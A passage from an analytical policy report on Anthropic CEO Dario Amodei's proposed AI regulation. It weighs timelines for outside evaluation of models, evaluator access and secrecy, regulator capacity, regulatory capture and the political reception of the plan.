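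These rules would set more of the schedule than any of the laws in the table. The first rule would require an assessment of Birch in July, when the developer's researchers began using it, instead of in October. The 60 to 90 days would give evaluators more time than Anthropic's 14-day wait. That would be enough for a three-week visit, several weeks of repairs and a short second visit, but not for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 beginners.

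Like the existing laws, the proposals mostly don't specify how good the tests must be. Thezvi supports requiring risk assessments and independent audits, but he notes that the major developers already test their models and use third parties. He asks who would judge the reports and what would happen after a bad result. He also doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. Giving a regulator the power to block releases would partly address these concerns, but the regulator would still need a standard for deciding when to block one.

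### Cost, secrecy and who benefits

Thezvi argues that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and annoying. CNA likewise reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These concerns are good reasons to control devices and vet evaluators, as OpenAI did, but weaker reasons to stop evaluators from saying whether a repair worked.

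Without outside access, the public has to rely on the company even for simple facts. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check the dates without publishing anything about the model.

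Another objection concerns the regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Competence is also a problem. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and thought the office lacked the capacity to follow frontier developments. They cited Britain's institute as proof that a government can recruit leading technical staff if it pays more than usual and hires quickly. Regulators can therefore acquire the skill, but a law that takes effect before they do might lead to hurried tests.

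Le Pogam also thinks that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies shut out competitors. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, makes the related argument that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that it already partly follows. Its proposed thresholds would spare small companies, so the burden would fall hardest on a company that had just grown large enough to be covered and had less money and fewer lawyers than its established rivals. A government could reduce that disadvantage by paying for the tests.

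Amodei's plan has so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei would respond by tightening export controls on chips, which he thinks would keep American companies far enough ahead to develop their models more carefully. Trump's objection applies mainly to the 60 to 90 days of waiting and the power to block training, and much less to a three-day return visit to check repairs, which would hardly slow a company down.
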